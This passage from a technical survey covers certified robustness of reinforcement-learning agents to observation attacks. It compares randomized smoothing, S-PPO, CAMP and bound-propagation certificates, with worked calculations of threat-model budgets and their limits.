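PPO agents for simulated robots tolerate noise better, so Sun and colleagues train them without a denoiser. The agent uses median smoothing during training, and the PPO update compares the new smoothed policy with the old one, so the network learns to perform well after smoothing.

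The table compares this with ordinary PPO and with PPO smoothed only at test time. The noise level is σ = 0.2 for both Walker and Hopper. Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest average return under four attacks.

| Task | PPO | Smoothed after training | S-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,301 / 275 | 3,582 / 401 | 4,552 / 944 |
| Hopper | 3,321 / 695 | 3,211 / 707 | 3,583 / 995 |
| Humanoid | 4,913 / 153 | 4,875 / 153 | 6,956 / 265 |
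| Ant | 6,141 / −1,817 | 6,106 / −1,817 | 5,654 / 474 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,371 / −489 | 5,272 / −490 | 5,140 / 2,648 |

Smoothing a finished PPO agent lowers its clean return by at most 17% here, far less than it does for the DQN agents, but it barely helps against attacks. S-PPO improved the worst attacked return on every task. Its clean return was higher than unsmoothed PPO's on three of the five tasks, and lower by 8% on Ant and 4% on HalfCheetah. Training with noise can therefore raise clean return, perhaps by discouraging movements that leave the robot close to falling.

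The Walker and Hopper figures come from the median agent of 15 training runs, so they are more trustworthy than results from a single network. Adding SA-PPO's penalty helped most on Walker, where the worst attacked return rose from 944 to 4,026 without lowering the clean return. On Hopper, adding the penalty also raised the worst attacked return but reduced the clean return to 2,894.

The noise-aware attack made little difference for S-PPO. On Walker, the agent without the penalty had a return of 944 under the strongest ordinary attack and 949 under the noise-aware version of that attack. This may be because the gradients of a small network that already acts smoothly change little from one noisy copy to the next.

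### How many noisy copies an agent needs

Evaluating 10,000 copies takes seconds per decision, but an agent can act using far fewer. Sun and colleagues measured the time and clean return for several sample sizes.

| Copies per step | Pong: seconds per step | Pong: return | Walker: seconds per step | Walker: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0042 | 18.2 | 0.0019 | 4,654 |
| 5 | 0.0092 | 20.4 | 0.0022 | 4,593 |
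| 10 | 0.0106 | 20.6 | 0.0026 | 4,442 |
| 100 | 0.1154 | 21.0 | 0.0094 | 4,552 |

An Atari game shows 60 frames per second, so an agent that decides on every fourth frame has 0.067 seconds per decision. It can easily process ten noisy copies of its input in that time, but not 100. Processing time grows slowly at first as copies are added, because a graphics card can process several at once.

Both agents become single-draw agents when they use one copy per step. The Pong agent then loses nearly three points, and its score varies much more between episodes. The Walker agent loses nothing, so it doesn't need to smooth over many copies to keep its clean return.

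More votes may still be necessary under attack. If there are two actions and 90% of the noisy copies favour the right one, a majority vote of five picks the wrong one less than 1% of the time. An attack of length 0.5σ, well within the certified radius of 1.28σ, raises that error rate to about 7%. With 100 votes, errors under this attack are practically impossible.

The main comparison lists a Pong score of 20.4 ± 0.5, the same as this test gives for five copies. Sun and colleagues therefore probably measured their DQN returns with five copies per step, although they computed the certified radii with 100. An agent that uses only five copies is less reliable than those radii suggest.

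### CAMP: training for a larger certified radius

Noise training optimizes return under noise and improves the certificate only indirectly. Wang and colleagues try to raise the certificate directly with CAMP (Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy), which trains DQN agents for the single-draw certificate of Kumar and colleagues.

The quantity they want to increase is the largest total budget at which the certified mean return stays above some target ξ. One normally finds it by trying different budgets, which gives no gradient for training. They first replace it with a simpler radius,

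σ · [ Φ⁻¹( (J̄ − J_min) / (J_max − J_min) ) − Φ⁻¹( (ξ − J_min) / (J_max − J_min) ) ],

where J̄ is the mean return under noise without an attack. In the example from the previous section, returns ranged from 0 to 200 with a mean of 189. For a target of 150, this radius is 0.92σ. The bound from the full distribution of returns allows about 1.03σ, so the simpler formula loses only a little here. It also shows that, for a fixed target and range, raising the mean return under noise enlarges the radius.

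The next step goes from the episode to single decisions. Attacks lower the return by changing actions, and CROP's radius for a single decision grows with the gap between the two highest averaged Q-values. CAMP therefore widens this gap on noisy observations with the loss

λ · max( 0, g − [ Q(s + η, a₁) − Q(s + η, a₂) ] ),

where a₁ and a₂ are the network's two preferred actions, λ is a weight and g is the target gap. Wang and colleagues set g to the whole range of Q-values in the current training batch. The step is a heuristic, because CROP's radius belongs to the value-smoothed agent and CAMP certifies the single-draw agent. It is plausible all the same, since a clear preference on each noisy copy should be harder to overturn.

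Adding this loss to ordinary Q-learning made the Q-values too high and training unstable. CAMP separates the two tasks. A reference network learns Q-values from noisy observations in the usual way. A primary network, the one that the agent will use, learns to imitate the reference network's preferences and also receives the gap loss. The gap loss should apply only where the reference network agrees that a₁ is better than a₂. (The printed formula checks the primary network instead, which always agrees with itself, but the accompanying text describes the check as the reference network's job.)

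The imitation loss converts each network's Q-values into probabilities and penalizes differences between the two networks' probabilities. With two actions, its gradient with respect to the gap is always smaller than 1 in magnitude, while the gap loss has a gradient of magnitude λ until the gap reaches g. When λ is at least 1, training therefore widens the gap all the way to g. The primary network's outputs then rank the actions but no longer estimate returns. This may be why the certified returns on Cartpole stayed mostly constant as λ varied from 0.5 to 16.

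Wang and colleagues certified each agent from 10,000 noisy games. On Cartpole and Highway, CAMP had higher certified returns than plain noise training at every noise level tested. The largest gain came on Cartpole with five frames and σ = 0.4, where CAMP doubled the certified return for total budgets between 0.2 and 1. The gains were smaller on one-round Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist. On these three games, the primary network trained for a million steps more after the reference network's 10 million, and the longer noise training might have produced part of the improvement.

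They also report the smallest gap between the top two Q-values in 10,000 Cartpole games. It was 0 for agents trained with plain noise and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. This difference is negligible, though they present it as evidence of greater robustness. Even if all Q-values lay within a range of 1, a gap of 0.0002 would give a value-smoothing radius of only about 0.00025σ. The typical gap would be more informative, because the smallest one may come from a moment when either action is fine.

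CAMP roughly doubles the training time on most tasks, from 12.7 to 27.9 hours on one H100 graphics card for Pong and from 7.0 to 13.8 hours for Highway. The deployed agent runs only the primary network, once per step. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested agents with the gap loss but without noise, to see whether the loss lowers returns. The returns were nearly the same as with ordinary training, and the largest drop was on five-frame Cartpole, from 199.5 to 195.8.

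It is less clear how stable these gains are across training runs. According to the instructions published with the code, DQN training "can be highly unstable" and results may vary between graphics cards. The noise-trained agents also performed differently from those of Kumar and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues attribute to differences in software library and pixel scale.

### A robust agent without smoothing

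*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* uses the certified radius during training but deploys an unsmoothed policy. Four agents share one PPO network and must reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without colliding. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 window with three binary layers (75 inputs in total), which mark obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. The success rate is the share of agents that arrive in time.

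The ordinary policy succeeds 95.8% of the time without an attack. In the worst of 21 attack settings, with changes of up to 0.20 per input, its success rate falls to 2.5%. The study tests two defences.

| Policy | Success without attack | Success in the worst attack setting |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0% | 77.5% |

Adv-PPO trains partly on attacked observations, penalizes changes in the policy's output near each observation, and keeps the version that performs best under attack. The attacks come from a fixed copy of the original policy. When the attacker learned alongside the agent, the policy soon collapsed to nearly deterministic behaviour.

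The second defence continues training from the best Adv-PPO policy and adds MACER, a loss from image classification that increases the smoothed policy's certified radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). MACER added only 2.4 percentage points on average across all attack settings (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.9), and most of its benefit was in the hardest settings. Applying the same loss after training, in a separate step that distils the finished policy into a new one, caused the success rate under no attack to collapse.

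The deployed policy acts on the clean observation instead of taking a vote over noisy copies, because voting at σ = 0.10 cut success to about 65%. Even a large radius for the vote would guarantee nothing about this policy, because the network could choose one action on almost all noisy copies and another on the clean observation, a single point that the noise practically never hits.

The certificate would not cover the tested attacks even if the agents did vote. A change of 0.20 in all 75 inputs has an ℓ2 norm of 1.73, more than eight times the largest mean radius in the study, 0.207.

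### Is the loss inherent?

The drop to 65% was avoidable, because each input can only be 0 or 1 and noise of 0.10 rarely makes one look like the other. Rounding each noisy input to the nearer value gets one wrong about 3 times in 10 million. Only about 2 in 100,000 observations would have an error in any of the 75 inputs, so a vote-smoothed policy that rounded its inputs first would keep nearly all of its success rate. The certificate would still hold, since the rounding counts as part of the base agent. Even without smoothing, rounding would undo any attack that changes every input by less than 0.5. The study deliberately excludes such preprocessing, so its results concern what training alone can achieve.

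A single-draw agent, which sees only one noisy copy of each observation, cannot avoid some losses. If two observations lie a distance d apart and need different actions, the agent's average accuracy over the two is at most Φ(d/(2σ)), which is 84% for d = 2σ, 97.7% for 4σ and 99.9% for 6σ.

In Pong, the noise levels in the experiments are far from this limit. If the ball covers four pixels and differs from the background by 0.5, moving it to a different place changes eight pixels, so d is 1.41. At σ = 0.1 that is 14σ, and confusing the two positions is practically impossible. The original DQN failed because it had never learned to process noisy frames, as S-DQN's recovery from −20.8 to 20.4 also shows. The noise can still hide smaller details, such as a paddle shift of a fraction of a pixel.

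In Cartpole, by contrast, the pole can tilt only 12 degrees either way before the episode ends, so the two extremes are 0.42 radians apart. With σ = 0.4, one reading of the angle identifies the direction of even the largest tilt only 70% of the time. Five readings of the same angle would raise this to 88%, and the velocity readings help too. An agent that sees several frames can tolerate more noise, but no training method can recover information that is missing from all its inputs combined.

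Voting can recover more, because the right action needs to win only a majority of the copies. The gripper from the first example failed at σ = 1.5 cm, but retraining the base agent to close for readings within 1.25 cm instead of 1 cm fixes it. The vote then ties when the object is almost exactly 1 cm from the centre, so with enough votes the smoothed gripper closes in the right places again and recovers its clean return. However, its certified radius at the centre is only 0.36 cm, compared with 0.94 cm for the original rule with less noise (σ = 0.3 cm).

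## Which attacks the guarantees cover

The guarantees for smoothed agents cover attacks that change only the observation and stay within an ℓ2 limit. A change too faint to see can exceed that limit if it affects every pixel of every frame. Some certificates that don't require noise cover such changes, but they protect only single decisions, not the return of a whole episode.

### Per-step and total budgets

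If an agent plays 250 steps and every decision has a certified radius of 0.1, an attacker who stays just below 0.1 at every step cannot change any action, even though the attack's total size is about 0.1 × √250 ≈ 1.6. The per-step certificate does not cover a change of 0.2 at a single step. The episode theorem with a total budget of 0.5 covers that single change but not the repeated changes of 0.1.

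Kumar and colleagues call their threat model more general than a per-step limit because the attacker can save the budget for decisive steps. This holds if the total budget is at least ε√H, where H is the number of steps in the episode, because the model then includes every attack with a per-step limit of ε. But this minimum budget grows with H, so the theorem's lower bound on the return falls as the episode gets longer, whereas certified radii at single steps do not shrink.

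### Altering a frame once or repeatedly

Kumar and colleagues let the attacker alter each frame only when it arrives. In the Atari games, that change persists for the four decisions that use the frame. Wu and colleagues let the attacker alter the whole input at every step, and their single-draw agent also draws new noise for the whole input at each step.

The same budget therefore allows different attacks. If the attacker alters one frame by 0.1 on arrival, the change affects four decisions and counts as 0.1 against the budget. If the attacker has to repeat the change at each of the four steps, it counts as 0.1 × √4 = 0.2.

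The first guarantee does not hold against an attacker who can rewrite stored frames, for instance through malware on the agent's computer. The theorem requires the attacker to act before the agent draws the noise, but by the time of the rewrite, the agent's actions may have revealed something about the noise in the old frame. Drawing new noise for the whole input at every step restores the guarantee, but the budget must then count the change to all four frames at every step.

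### How large is a faint change to every pixel?

An 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. Changing each by one brightness level, or 1/255, gives an ℓ2 size of √7,056 / 255, or about 0.33, the same as changing a single pixel by 84 levels. If every frame is changed this way over the 250 steps of Kumar and colleagues' Freeway task, the total ℓ2 size is 0.33 × √250, or about 5.2.

If the agent succeeds in 95% of episodes without an attack, the theorem guarantees a success rate above one half only for budgets below 1.645σ. To cover the faint change, σ must exceed about 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

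| Observation and change | ℓ2 size per step | Steps | Total | σ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 84 × 84 frame, 1/255 per pixel | 0.33 | 250 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Four such frames, altered again at every step | 0.66 | 250 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Colour image of 210 × 160 pixels, 1/255 per colour value | 1.25 | 500 | 27.8 | 16.9 |
| Hopper, 11 readings, 0.075 per reading | 0.25 | 1,000 | 7.9 | 4.8 |

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) takes the size of the Hopper attack from earlier work and describes an ℓ∞ limit at each step as the standard setting for such attacks. The Hopper attack would require a σ about 24 times the 0.2 that Sun and colleagues used for their smoothed Hopper agents.

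Noise with σ = 3.2 would hide most of what matters on the screen. For the four-pixel Pong ball in the previous section, an agent seeing one noisy frame could distinguish two positions only 59% of the time. Some Freeway agents keep their score at σ = 4, but this may be because they hardly use the picture.

At σ = 0.1, the guarantee keeps the success rate above one half only for budgets up to 0.16. An attacker would use up that budget by changing about 1,760 pixels, a quarter of one frame, by one brightness level each over the whole episode.

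The bound is this low because the theorem has to hold for all networks, and some would be that fragile. One example is an agent that acts on the average brightness of a frame. Noise with σ = 0.1 mostly cancels in the average, leaving a standard deviation of 0.1/84, or about 0.0012. A shift of 1/255 in every pixel moves the average by 0.0039, more than three standard deviations.

Certificates for single decisions need far less noise. The faint change to a four-frame input has size 0.66 at each decision. If 10,000 votes were unanimous at each of 250 steps, a σ of about 0.21 would certify all the actions with 95% confidence, and in a deterministic game the return would stay the same. Real agents' votes are rarely unanimous throughout an episode, because the top actions are nearly tied at many steps in these games.

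### Other norms

The faint change to Freeway's frames has an ℓ1 norm of about 6,900, so the ℓ1 version of ReCePS does not cover it. The ℓ0 version by Mu and colleagues limits the number of changed actions, not pixels.

The ℓ2 theorem implies a guarantee against attacks that change a limited number of pixels, because when pixel values range from 0 to 1, changing k pixels has an ℓ2 size of at most √k. But at σ = 0.1, switching a single pixel from black to white has a size of 10σ, far more than any useful certificate covers.

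Randomly blanking out pixels would be a better kind of noise against this attack. Suppose the agent blanks out a random 90% of the pixels in each new frame before acting. A changed pixel then reaches the network with probability 10%, so an attacker who changes one pixel in one frame can lower the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, however large the change. The agent would have to learn to play from the remaining 10% of the picture, and this defence would be useless against faint changes to every pixel. Wu and colleagues say their methods can be extended to other norms, but they develop and test only the ℓ2 case.

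### Attacks on the smoothed agents

Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed DQN agents with the same budget-saving attack they used on the undefended ones, but averaged every Q-value over 128 noisy copies. They kept the same 128 noise samples for all gradient steps on an observation. The attacker also accounted for the noise the agent had actually drawn for the older frames. The search stopped when the targeted action had the highest average Q-value.

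The attack targeted only actions that fell short of the best one by at least a set threshold. Kumar and colleagues tried three or four thresholds per task, ran 1,000 episodes for each, and plotted the most damaging result. For Mountain Car, where the action is continuous, the attacker minimized the action's Q-value plus a penalty on the size of the change. The returns stayed above the certified bounds, but Kumar and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is because the bounds are loose or because the attack is weak.

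The attack is probably much weaker than it could be, because its stopping rule suits an agent that acts on averages rather than on a single draw. Suppose the agent takes the right action on 90% of the copies and a push of 1.28σ makes the two averages equal. The attack stops there, although the agent still takes the right action half the time. If the attacker has only 0.5σ left, the attack does nothing, even though a push of 0.5σ would raise the chance of a wrong action from 10% to 22%.

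Spreading the attack budget over many decisions can do much more damage than using it all on one. In an episode with 100 equally important decisions of this kind, a perturbation of 1.28σ on one decision adds 0.4 wrong actions on average. A perturbation of 0.128σ on each of the 100 uses the same budget and adds 2.4. An attack that only makes changes large enough to switch the preferred action cannot spread its budget this way.

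The bounds are probably also loose, at least for Pong, where one disturbance cannot determine everything that follows. The experiment cannot separate the two causes. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the single-draw agent would be a better test, since it could learn to spread its budget.

Even learned attackers can make an agent look too robust if researchers try only a few. Andam and colleagues tested 432 settings of PA-AD, the attack from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, against six defences. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence overlapped little with those against another, so they used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. They also found that averaging over attackers can favour an agent that fails catastrophically against a few. Their agents use no smoothing, but a test with only three or four thresholds could overstate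 robustness in the same way.

### Certificates that need no noise

One can also bound a network's outputs directly from its weights. Interval bound propagation replaces each input with the range of values it could have under attack, then calculates each neuron's range layer by layer. If the lowest possible Q-value of one action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other, no attack within the limit can change the agent's choice.

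These ranges can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over the layers. CROWN, another method that Andam and colleagues describe, uses linear bounds and gives the exact answer here. But its bounds also become loose in large networks unless training keeps them tight.

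CARRL uses output bounds to choose the action with the best worst-case value. Suppose a car's true state could be anything within the attack limit of what it observes. If driving on is worth between −100 and 0 in those states and braking is always worth −1, the car brakes. Kumar and colleagues point out that an earlier version of this method guarantees only the network's estimate of the Q-value, not the reward the agent will receive. The estimate may be wrong, and it assumes good decisions at later steps, which the attacker can disrupt.

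SA-MDP certifies that an action stays the same. The SA-MDP networks that Wu and colleagues tested were trained to resist changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, and Zhang and colleagues could certify every step of a Pong episode for networks trained this way. For faint changes to the whole image, this guarantee is much stronger than the episode theorem's at any noise level a Pong agent can tolerate.

A third approach limits how fast the network's outputs can change with its input. If no action's score can change by more than L times the largest change to any pixel, a lead of g over the next-best action certifies changes of up to g/(2L) in every pixel. With L = 10 and a lead of 0.2, this is 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels. Nie, Ji and colleagues proposed policy networks with an ℓ∞ limit of this kind in 2024. A small L makes large radii easier to certify but restricts how sharply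 the policy can respond to details that matter.

| Method | Attack limit | Observations | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-draw smoothing | ℓ2, whole episode | Small or large | Lower bound on the return, at a chosen confidence |
| CARRL | Per step; ℓ2 in Wu and colleagues' tests | Small only | Lower bound on the network's Q-value |
| SA-MDP | ℓ∞, per step | Atari frames, after suitable training | Same action at each certified step |
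| Lipschitz-bounded network | ℓ∞, per step | Depends on the network | Same action if its lead is large enough |

The last three methods require access to the network's weights, but their certificates have no sampling error. Smoothing needs only the network's outputs and works for any architecture. It can also bound the return when some actions change, which the other methods cannot do without a search like the one in CROP-LoRE.

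Andam and colleagues use output bounds to estimate the return under attack during training. Their method, Advis, calculates how far an attacker could lower the probability of each good action in a recorded episode. If an episode contains two good actions, each with probability 0.8, and an attack could lower both to 0.6, the episode gets a weight of (0.6/0.8)², or about 0.56. A return of 10 then counts as 5.6, which serves as a training signal but is not a proven bound.

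Improving robustness can still reduce clean return, even when a method avoids noise. On Hopper, an Advis agent's worst return against any of the learned attackers was 1,569, compared with 1,129 for an agent trained with SA-PPO's penalty. However, the Advis agent's clean return was lower, at 2,600 compared with 3,555.

### Attacks outside the threat model

None of these certificates covers a change in the environment's dynamics. If someone polishes the corridor floor, the robot may slide two cells instead of one and fall down the stairs, even though its sensor is accurate. The proof of the episode theorem compares two episodes in which the environment follows the same rules, so a success rate measured on the old floor does not apply to the new one.

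A hostile opponent is a similar case, because its moves change the true state of the game rather than the agent's observations of it. A certificate for one-round Pong holds for the opponent used in the test episodes, and a stronger opponent could win more often without tampering with the observations.

The guarantees partly cover poisoned training data. The theorem holds for any base agent, including one that an attacker has trained to fail when a particular pattern appears. If the pattern's total ℓ2 size is within the budget, the certified return still holds when the pattern appears. A larger pattern can still trigger the failure, and test episodes without the pattern would not reveal it.

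Large visible changes are also outside the guarantee. Covering a 10 × 10 patch of white pixels with a black sticker has an ℓ2 size of 10 in a single frame, or 100σ at σ = 0.1. However, changes of the same size can differ in how much harm they do. Erasing a Pong ball of 2 × 2 pixels that differs from its background by 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of 1, and so does moving the ball sideways by one pixel, which would rarely affect play.
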